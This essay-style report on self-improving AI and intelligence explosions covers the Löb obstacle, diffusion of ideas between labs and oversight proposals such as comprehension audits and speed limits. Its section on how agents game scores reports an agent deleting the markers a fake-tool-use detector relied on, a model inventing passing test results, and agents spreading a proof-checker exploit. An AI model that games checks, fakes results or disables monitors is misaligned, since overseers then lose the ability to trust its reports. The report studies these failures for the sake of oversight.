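Unlimited time wouldn't solve every problem with proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, considered an agent that acts only on proofs and wants to build a successor that does the same, using the same axioms. The agent would have to reason like this:

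1. I may build the successor only if I can prove that whatever it does will be good.
2. I can't check all its actions in advance, because a successor worth building will think of things that I haven't.
3. I do know that it will act only after proving that the action is good.
4. If it proves that an action is good, then the action really is good.

The two agents share their axioms, so step 4 amounts to the claim "whatever my axioms prove is true". Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out because a system of this kind can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only for statements X that it can already prove.

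The case where X is "0 = 1" shows why. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable in the system, then 0 = 1" means the same as "0 = 1 is not provable in the system". A system that proved this would prove its own consistency, and Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

The agent can therefore approve only actions it has checked itself, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter. It could instead trust a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong system can prove a weaker one reliable. But then each generation can prove less than its parent, so an agent that starts with ten extra layers of axioms can approve a line of at most ten successors.

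In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. This may offer a way around the obstacle the theorem poses. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would trust their successors, so Demski and colleagues sketch some results of that kind.

In the simplest case, an agent chooses a complete plan in advance, with a response to everything it might observe. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another plan with the same outward behavior and no rewriting. If only behavior affects the outcome, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that works everything out in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. Their second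 result covers an agent that decides one step at a time, but it requires the agent to believe that its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

The Löb obstacle is a weak argument against an intelligence explosion because it rules out only a kind of certainty that no AI developer has ever had about its next model. The later results also concern whether an agent would keep its goals and ways of deciding, not whether a change makes it more capable. The obstacle matters more for safety, since an AI that quickly redesigned itself would be relying on evidence that could mislead it.

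### Scores and how agents game them

Practical systems use test scores instead of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent described earlier, uses programming tests to select which changes to keep, on the assumption that agents that do better on the tests will also be better at improving themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its descendants' scores. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. Both systems rely on test scores that accurately measure what the agents can do.

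In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to stop a language model from faking tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote what looked like a command to run tests, then made up results in which every test passed. To catch this, they had the software add a marker to the log each time an agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the tool use was fake. An agent could score up to 2 points.

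Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a partial but real solution, which included deleting faked results from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, although its instructions said to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer catch the model if it faked results.

In a self-improving system, faking a result is worse than giving an ordinary wrong answer, because a high score makes an agent more likely to become the parent of later agents. The agents in this experiment couldn't see the code that detected faking. Zhang and colleagues saw more cheating when agents could see it, so hiding the code helped but didn't solve the problem.

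Groups of agents can spread a way of cheating as easily as a discovery. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that 34 of the 71 tasks passed because of a shortcut like this. Some agents pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers, and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. Paglieri and colleagues think the group could have contained the cheating if the whistleblowers had been able to punish cheaters or reach the experimenters.

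Mathematics has unusually good tests, but even these leave something for a reader to check. Lean, a widely used proof checker, confirms that each step of a proof follows from the last, but it can't check whether the theorem means what its author intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a theorem in the theory of gases that was true only because one of its definitions covered nothing except zero. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer caught the mistake. In another case, an audit threw out 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, which exposes placeholders but not misleading definitions. A reader has to check the definitions, but a theorem and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

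### How science checks itself

On the many-minds view, researchers catch one another's mistakes. They review papers before publication, repeat experiments, and look for flaws in their rivals' work.

Each of these checks is weaker than people tend to assume, according to evidence collected by Gusev and Bernal Neira. When experimenters planted errors in a manuscript, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of them. Large replication projects reproduced 36 percent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics. One researcher tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers from the text alone and succeeded with 63.5 percent.

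Science makes progress anyway, partly because researchers build on the results that matter and find out when a method doesn't work. Researchers can also reach the same result independently. In August 2026, an Anthropic model proved that more than 66 percent of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, lie on a particular line. The mathematician Youness Lamzouri then reached the same bound by a different method, which is better evidence than a second reading of the first proof would be.

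Checking research takes time and attention, and AI has greatly increased the amount of work to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field and told them to keep making progress. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced 45 potential papers and 8 plans for laboratory experiments. If each paper or plan takes three working days to check, one person would need more than seven months to check them all. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error so far, but they have checked only some of the output.

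The same pressure is visible across science. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. Of those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Scientists also have more to read. In early measurements, researchers who showed signs of using generative AI posted 36 to 60 percent more preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. Part of the difference may be because productive researchers adopt AI sooner.

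If researchers can't check results as fast as AI produces them, they can wait for the checks, which slows progress, or build on unchecked results and risk passing on errors. But AI can do some of the checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers, which people rarely have time to do, and raised substantial concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers.

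Gusev and Bernal Neira also propose that experts check a random sample of the results that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the exercise with each new model. The sample needn't be large. If 3 percent of the accepted results were wrong, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, whether the AI had accepted ten thousand results or ten million. A field could use the error rate to judge how far to trust its AI reviewers, provided that the experts can recognise errors.

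### Clear scores and judgement

A computer can score only some of the work in AI research. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, described earlier, worked on ten failures that could each be measured by a test, so they could try a method, check the score and try again.

Judgements about whether research is new or important are harder to score. Even expert reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly, so there is often no firm answer to compare an AI's judgement with. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite two 2026 studies of AI reviewers. In one, agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. In the other, 18 models compared a paper with an earlier source and decided whether its task, problem and method were new. The models often reached the right verdict, but much less often supported it with sound evidence and reasoning.

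Those 18 models were all older than the ones Gusev and Bernal Neira ran themselves, and newer models may do better. Anthropic's models have already improved at choosing what to do next in an AI research project, as described earlier.

Two other results suggest that AI agents do better research when a program scores their attempts. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two papers on open-ended research problems, and experts rejected both. ScientistTwo, a Google system that uses the same model for its coding and experiments, worked on problems that came with a program to score each attempt. It beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems, and nine human reviewers judged a sample of its papers to be about as good as accepted conference papers. The scoring program may explain only part of the difference, because the two systems differed in other ways and Google evaluated its own system.

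The gap could persist because developers also use automatic scores for training. A model can attempt a programming problem millions of times and learn from each result. Finding out whether a research proposal was good may take months, and until then the only available score is expert opinion.

### Progress where checking is cheap

Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which make it useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at improving AI software while its ability to run a business, say, improved much more slowly. In that case, algorithmic efficiency would explode without producing Good's ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at everything.

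Narrow improvements could still lead to broad ones. A system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost any job.

Even the narrow loop could stall, because developing a model involves several kinds of work and AI may speed up only some of them. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two processes that are both necessary and whose computing costs add up:

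1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose that AI can improve only the second process, perhaps because its results are easier to check, and that each process accounts for half the cost at the start.

| Improvement in A₂ | Improvement in A | Gain in A from a further 1% gain in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | none yet | 0.5% |
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 0.33% |
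| 10 times | 1.82 times | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 0.01% |

Overall efficiency can never double, however good the second process gets, because the first process still uses as many resources as before. Each further gain in A₂ improves the AI less, which leaves it less able to find the next gain, so the feedback loop weakens. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". The loop can sustain itself for a while and then become too weak to continue doing so, unless AI starts to improve the first process as well.

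Some kinds of work also leave little room for improvement. If code already gets half of the theoretical maximum performance out of a chip, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with jobs whose results are easy to check, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and least with designing new model architectures. Their argument is from first principles, and they would like somebody to measure the effect. The most impressive figures from inside AI companies tend to come from work that is easy to check. For example, Claude Mythos Preview made a piece of Anthropic's training code about 52 times as fast, which can be confirmed by timing the code. If that code accounted for half the cost of training a model, the speedup would cut the total by 49 percent.

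The bottleneck in checking new architectures may be temporary. Checking one is expensive mainly because it takes a large training run, which a company with enough chips can do. More compute won't help as much with judging research taste, because people disagree about the right answer.

### Whether copies can check each other

A company with a million AI researchers could assign half of them to check the other half's work. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes as the researchers they check.

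An independent second test of the same quality would let through about 8 good changes and only 2 or 3 bad ones from this section's opening example. If the second test repeated 40 percent of the first one's mistakes, about 20 bad changes would get through. If it repeated all of them, it would catch none of the bad changes the first test missed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula for averaging correlated estimates given earlier, N judges with correlation ρ are worth

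N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, this gives about 3.5. More judges would add little, since even a million would be worth fewer than five. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel that did worse, with nine judges worth about two.

Those panels combined different models, and copies of a single model probably share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base design, and when they were more accurate. Hossain and colleagues likewise found stronger dependence among the leading models, including those from different companies.

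A copy can still catch a careless slip, because it starts fresh and may not make the same one. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs, every result had to pass review by an agent with no memory of the work. The agents once reported guaranteed bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by an agent, found that their checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected, and only 188 of the bounds survived. But these runs used models from two developers, so they don't show what copies of one model could catch by themselves. A copy is much less likely to notice a mistake that comes from something the model never learned or learned wrongly.

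A company can make its checks more independent by using another developer's model, a formal proof, a rerun of the experiment or a human expert. Copies of the same model are good enough when a reliable test is available, but different minds help much more than extra copies when the decision depends on judgement. This may be the best argument for the many-minds view. But if the leading models' mistakes keep growing more alike, a community of AIs from many companies may supply less independent judgement than its size suggests.

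## How ideas spread between developers

Leading models from different companies probably make similar mistakes partly because the companies build them in similar ways. Nearly all the companies use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and train their models on much of the same text. So AI developers have learned a great deal from one another. If a company's discoveries stayed inside it during an intelligence explosion, that company could pull far ahead, as in the single-system view. The whole field would advance together if rivals soon copied the discoveries or made them independently.

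### Two forecasts from 2008

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the chance that a single AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent.

Hanson (2008), in *Friendliness Factors*, considered what determines how far ahead the best firm ends up when several compete to make a product such as the next lawnmower or cell phone. The gap is wider if the firms start with unequal resources, if early wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It is narrower if firms buy parts from each other, because a winner's gains then help its suppliers too, or if information leaks, especially when shared standards make a rival's ideas easy to use. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason the pioneers of farming and industry never got nearly as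 far ahead as our form of life, which seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Others could learn what those pioneers were doing.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but thought AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and build further knowledge on that concept, so their thoughts would in effect be written in different languages, even if they ran identical code. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble. An AI could easily change its own code, but a differently built AI couldn't use the change without a lot of translation. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's improvements, and the further gains that built on them, would probably stay with that AI.

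Hanson replied that almost every new technology begins in many incompatible forms and then settles on one. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. When people find out what works best, they adopt it as a standard, and improvements become easy to share.

AI has since developed much as Hanson expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, calls him the clear winner on this point. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech and images as well as text, and developers routinely reuse parts of one network in another. Yudkowsky did better on some other questions. For example, Hanson had hopes for Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that modern AI turned out not to need.

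But that record comes mostly from years when AI researchers published what they found, so it shows that ideas can spread easily, but not whether companies will let them. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with whoever made them because they would be hard to transfer. They turned out to be easy to transfer, which gives companies a reason to hide them.

Hanson later wrote that a takeover by one small team would require a very powerful set of undiscovered innovations in AI design, which the team would have to find first and keep secret for long enough (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He doubted that such a set exists, because he still thought that progress comes mostly from small steps.

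The results from Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against his view, because two discoveries, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, produced most of the efficiency gains they could explain. But Google and DeepMind published these discoveries, so neither company got a lasting monopoly, since a big discovery gives one company a big lead only if the company can keep it secret.

### How fast knowledge leaks between firms

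The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon their rivals learned about their development plans and new technology. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he reported that rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. Rivals who knew how a product worked still had to learn to make it. In an earlier study of 48 products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators needed about 70 percent as much time as the innovator and about 65 percent as much money.

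Knowledge may also spread faster to people nearby. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) paired each patent that cited an earlier patent with a control, a patent of about the same date and in the same technology class that did not cite it. After excluding firms' citations of their own patents, the paper found that the citing patents were two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan area as the cited patent. This local advantage faded slowly.

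In *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (2005), Thompson and Fox-Kean challenged the practice of matching control patents by technology class. These classes are broad, so a control patent might come from a different industry based elsewhere. When the two researchers matched patents by narrower subclasses, they found no clear evidence that inventors in the same city or state were more likely to cite each other, though inventors in the same country still were. Citations are also a rough measure of learning, because patent examiners add many of them, sometimes for work the inventor had never heard of.

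Both studies suggest that a Chinese developer would tend to learn of an American discovery later than an American rival would. The effect is probably weaker for AI than for the 1980 patents, since anyone with an internet connection can read a paper or question a chatbot.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are useful for measuring the delay in AI because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That is a gap of 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

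The delay between frontier and open-weight models depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test using photos of half-built IKEA furniture. A British government institute had estimated 4 to 7 months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

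These figures may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind when the questions were public, but 8 to 10 months behind when they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, and followers may do more of this than leaders.

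A delay in months also doesn't show how long catching up will take. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts it as 3.4 months behind, because a closed model had reached the same score that much earlier. But the best closed model already scored 60, and the calculation doesn't predict when an open model would reach that score.

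### How ideas get out

Sometimes a developer can reproduce a rival's advance after learning only that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, without explaining how to train one. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which did about as well as o1 on many tests. DeepSeek published both the model's weights and an account of its training, so other developers could skip much of the search for a training method that worked.

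Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several top researchers to found Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to automate AI research. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, another startup, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids employees to take documents, but researchers who leave remember which experiments failed.

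Discovery Loop has money and computing power from Google, a kind of arrangement Hanson listed in 2008. Firms with a stake in each other mind less if the other wins, so they can share more.

The most direct way to copy a model is *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compared distillation with trial-and-error training on reasoning problems, starting both from the same open model with 32 billion parameters. The version trained by trial and error solved 47 percent of the questions from a difficult mathematics contest. The distilled version, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1, a better reasoner, solved 72.6 percent.

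Distillation has limits. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that early models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident style but few of its abilities. DeepSeek probably did better because it started from a stronger model and used examples that showed the reasoning in full. Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, since a model that only imitates has no obvious way to overtake its teacher.

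AI companies take seriously the threat of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

### A hint may be enough

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof involves much less information. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work behind Buckmaster and Alpöge's rival announcement. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, and OpenAI says Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model.

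Outsiders can't tell who is right, but neither account is encouraging for a company that hopes to keep a lead through secrecy. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI only needed to hear that good mathematicians were making progress with a particular strategy, not to see any of the proof. Such a hint fits in one sentence and could save a rival months on approaches that lead nowhere. A company with 10,000 agents can make unusually good use of the hint, because it can put them all on the promising approach the same day.

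If OpenAI is right, two groups reached closely related results within a day of each other without any leak. Both used the public strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Secrecy wouldn't have kept either group ahead for long, because the other was already close to a similar result.

The comparison with AI research is imperfect. Every mathematician knew that the Navier–Stokes problem existed and what would count as solving it. But a company that finds a better way to train models can hide that it has found anything, so its rivals may not know there is something to look for.

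### What companies now keep to themselves

Anthropic evidently worries about hints, since it redacted much of METR's evidence to avoid speeding up other developers. METR notes that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, so rivals learned that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast, but not how it was doing so.

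Companies also keep whole models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported on an unreleased model that Anthropic used heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release. The model was noticeably better than its predecessor at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year.

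By November the gap between internal and released models had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, describes internal models at both companies as far more powerful than anything they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many employees doubt that such models can ever be released safely, and some people inside and outside the companies want to keep future ones internal. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

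A model that stays inside a company can speed up the company's own research, but rivals can't distill it. It also doesn't appear in public measurements of the leader's advantage. Suppose a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it. An open model that trails the released version by four months is then eight months behind what the company's own researchers had. (Followers may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be smaller.)

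A company that sells only its second-best model earns less money to spend on chips. Mills mentions a compromise in which companies keep their best models to themselves and sell products built with them for fields such as science and mathematics. Rivals would learn less from such a product than from the model itself.

### A six-month lead at three times the pace

A delay that looks harmless today could matter much more if progress sped up. Epoch's open-weight gap of 8 points in four months implies that the best models improve by about 2 points a month. At that pace, a leader would be about 12 points ahead of a rival that does no research of its own and only reproduces what the leader had six months earlier.

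Now suppose the leader starts improving three times as fast, at 6 points a month, and the copying delay stays the same. The table counts the rival's score at the start of this speedup as zero.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 6 | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| 12 | 84 | 48 | 36 |

For the first six months, the rival is still copying work the leader did at the old pace, so the gap in capability widens. After that, the rival improves as fast as the leader, and the gap stays at three times its original size, although the rival has been six months behind throughout.

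The wider gap could then widen further. At the 9 percent per point that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a 12-point advantage multiplies a company's research effort by about 2.8, and a 36-point advantage multiplies it by about 22. The second figure applies their average far beyond the 16 points it came from, so it shows only the direction of the effect. If the leader kept accelerating, a fixed delay would mean a growing gap, which is why Ord expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

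This result depends on the delay staying fixed. If imitators always need about 70 percent as long as innovators, as they did in Mansfield's study, tripling the speed of research should also cut the delay to a third. The rival would be two months behind, and the gap would be 12 points again.

AI would probably speed up some parts of copying. A rival's AI could rewrite its training code in hours once somebody knew what to change. But the rival might hear about the change only when an employee switched jobs or the leader released a product, and AI does little to speed up either. The rival also has weaker AI, and it may need months and a large stock of chips to train its own version. So the delay would probably shrink, though by less than the leader's speed-up, and the gap would end up between 12 and 36 points.

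A leader that stopped releasing its best models at about the time it sped up would widen the gap further, because the delay would grow just as the leader began making more progress each month. But if the leader's progress levelled off, even the pure imitator in the example would catch up completely six months later. A temporary lead would then matter only if the leader had used it to gain something that rivals couldn't copy, such as most of the world's new chips.

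### Inside a company and out in the economy

Ideas spread fastest among copies of one model. When a company trains a better version, it can replace every copy at once, as OpenAI did during its work on Navier–Stokes. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2008, when he wrote that AIs with the same design and programmers might, with a fair amount of work, pass on what they learned. His argument that improvements stay local therefore fits a company full of copies better than a single machine.

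Advances spread much more slowly into the wider economy. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies faster. AI should spread faster still, because people can use it on phones and computers they already own. Even with access, Axios points out, companies have to redesign how they work, and employees have to decide when to trust systems that change faster than anyone can evaluate them.

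*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, makes the same point with a thought experiment. If research sped up tenfold but people did not, it would be as if technology had advanced at its usual rate over the past century while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

An intelligence explosion could happen inside AI companies before the rest of the economy widely adopts AI, because the companies use their own models for research. Slow adoption would still limit their revenue, and therefore how many chips they could buy.

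If companies reserve their best models for internal use, that would be a bigger obstacle for the version of the many-minds view that Evans and colleagues favour, in which billions of people and trillions of AI agents build on each other's work. Most of those people would use models well behind the companies' own, and wouldn't see many of the discoveries they are supposed to build on.

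## Where each kind of explosion could be watched or stopped

A company that keeps its best models to itself also controls who can see what they do, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way there before anyone outside noticed. How people might notice it, and what they could do about it, depends on the kind of explosion.

| Source of the explosion | What people could watch | What people could stop | Main difficulty |
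|---|---|---|---|
| One self-improving system | Its developer and its weights | Its permission to change itself | It may make changes faster than people can review them |
| A workforce of copies | How much compute the company gives to AI research, and how much of the research AI does | New training runs, and the compute for running copies | The company holds nearly all the evidence |
| Many AIs and people | Shared infrastructure, publications and markets | An agent's access to the services it depends on | Nobody is in charge of the whole |

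A single system looks easiest to control, because its developer can guard the weights and refuse to let it change itself. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of AI scientists, called for a rule that no AI may copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule is easy to follow if the AI improves slowly. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, and one person could have reviewed 80 changes. But if a system edited the code around its model once a minute, somebody would have to approve 1,440 changes a day. Training a new model takes months, which leaves much more time to decide whether to allow it.

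A workforce of copies needs many chips, and companies already track their chips closely to control costs. A company can therefore give its AI researchers less compute or refuse to start the next training run. For example, Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, though the pause did not apply to other companies.

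A large community of AIs and people has no owner who could order a pause. But its agents depend on cloud providers, payment services and websites that host models, any of which can refuse to serve them, though a website can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Journals could hold back dangerous methods, but people working on defences wouldn't see them either. Customers and insurers could refuse to deal with an agent unless somebody is liable for what it does.

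### Measuring how much of the research AI does

In their September 2026 report, Chan and colleagues ask governments to get better information about automated AI research, develop ways to slow or stop it, and prepare society for its effects. To get that information, they want auditors working inside the leading companies. They also want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes decisions. METR needed Anthropic's consent to examine the company, but an auditor with legal powers wouldn't.

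*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) had already set out fourteen metrics of this kind. (Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research group, is the lead author of both papers.) Several of the metrics track what the paper calls the *oversight gap*, the amount of oversight a company's research needs minus the amount it gets. AI can widen the gap because it produces more work to check, and because people who no longer write code lose the detailed knowledge they need to check it. AI can also narrow the gap, because AI systems doing research leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept.

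| What a company would report | What a change could mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on compute | A rise suggests that AI is doing more of the work | Dearer chips or bigger training runs |
| Compute used for each activity | More compute for running AI internally suggests more automation | More efficient software, or changes in customer demand |
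| Number of researchers | A fall suggests more automation, and leaves fewer people to check the work | Funding or a change of strategy |
| Defects in AI-written work | A rise suggests that oversight is falling behind | A new definition of "defect" |
| Actions AI may take without approval | A longer list means that more depends on AI | Staff may not follow the formal rules |

Each metric has several possible explanations, so the metrics are most useful together. If AI takes part in more big decisions at a company while the AI's work contains more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone.

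The compute figures would also help outsiders work out the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, a number Cunningham and colleagues needed but couldn't get. With that number, outsiders could estimate much better whether the feedback loop sustains itself. The fourteen metrics don't include generation time, which Ord wants developers to report.

Most of these metrics describe automation that has already happened, so they may give little warning. Suppose AI does 95 percent of a company's research tasks, but progress still waits for people to choose the research direction. Automating that last task could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the metrics. Companies would also collect most of the figures themselves, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

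Proposals differ on who should see the numbers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive ones in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish information about automation so that outside experts can study the trends. Publication would allow better scrutiny, but some of the details could help rivals catch up.

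### Approving work that nobody understands

Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. An AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the person doesn't have to understand the result. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

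Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and propose a test for it:

1. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to the way the company trains models.
2. The people responsible for the work explain it to the auditor without help from AI.
3. The auditor grades them as a group. At least one of them has to understand each key aspect, including the design and what the code does. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does any better than the rest of the field can.
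4. If they fail, they stop developing that work, along with any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem.
5. If a team keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the releases affected.

The audits would limit research to the pace at which people can learn, so a company racing its rivals would probably resist them. Their main advantage over metrics is that they make it clear when work has to stop, whereas nobody knows how much automation is too much. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one AI researcher warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. Comprehension audits share some of this weakness, since a team could understand every experiment it ran and still build something it couldn't control.

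Bodkin and colleagues also found that people in leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and writing fewer review comments per line. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, although they would also write fewer comments if the code had improved.

### Speed limits, pauses and caps

Ord lists restrictions that laws, industry standards or company policies could place on self-improvement. They include careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a limit on monthly capability gains, enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some approaches. Chan and colleagues also propose a speed limit. They would set safety requirements that a company must meet before continuing development, keep AI research on isolated networks, and prepare ways to shut down high-stakes experiments.

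A speed limit on AI progress would need a measure of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models have recently gained about 2 points a month on that index, so a government might set the limit at 4 points a month. A developer doesn't know how capable a model is until it has trained it, so the limit would mostly work by delaying the use of new models. For example, if a new model turned out to be 16 points better than the previous one, the company couldn't start using it until four months after it started using the previous one.

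Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Eli Lifland and colleagues to impose such a delay directly, by requiring companies to wait before using a new model for AI research. This would lengthen every round of self-improvement. In the earlier example, each round took half as long as the one before, and infinitely many fitted into six months. With a one-month wait after every round, only six would fit into the first year and twelve into the second.

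The lag wouldn't limit how much AI improves in each round. A company might respond by saving up its improvements for one big jump, and Ord considers big jumps dangerous because society gets no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. A lag on new models also wouldn't apply to an AI that improves the code around a model already in use. A good policy would probably need both a lag and a limit on the size of each gain.

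Lifland and colleagues would also cap the compute a company may use to make its models more capable. A cap could limit both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they run. Keep the Future Human gives example limits of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running AI. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run above the limit. The request would cover companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there. A licensing system would follow within about a year.

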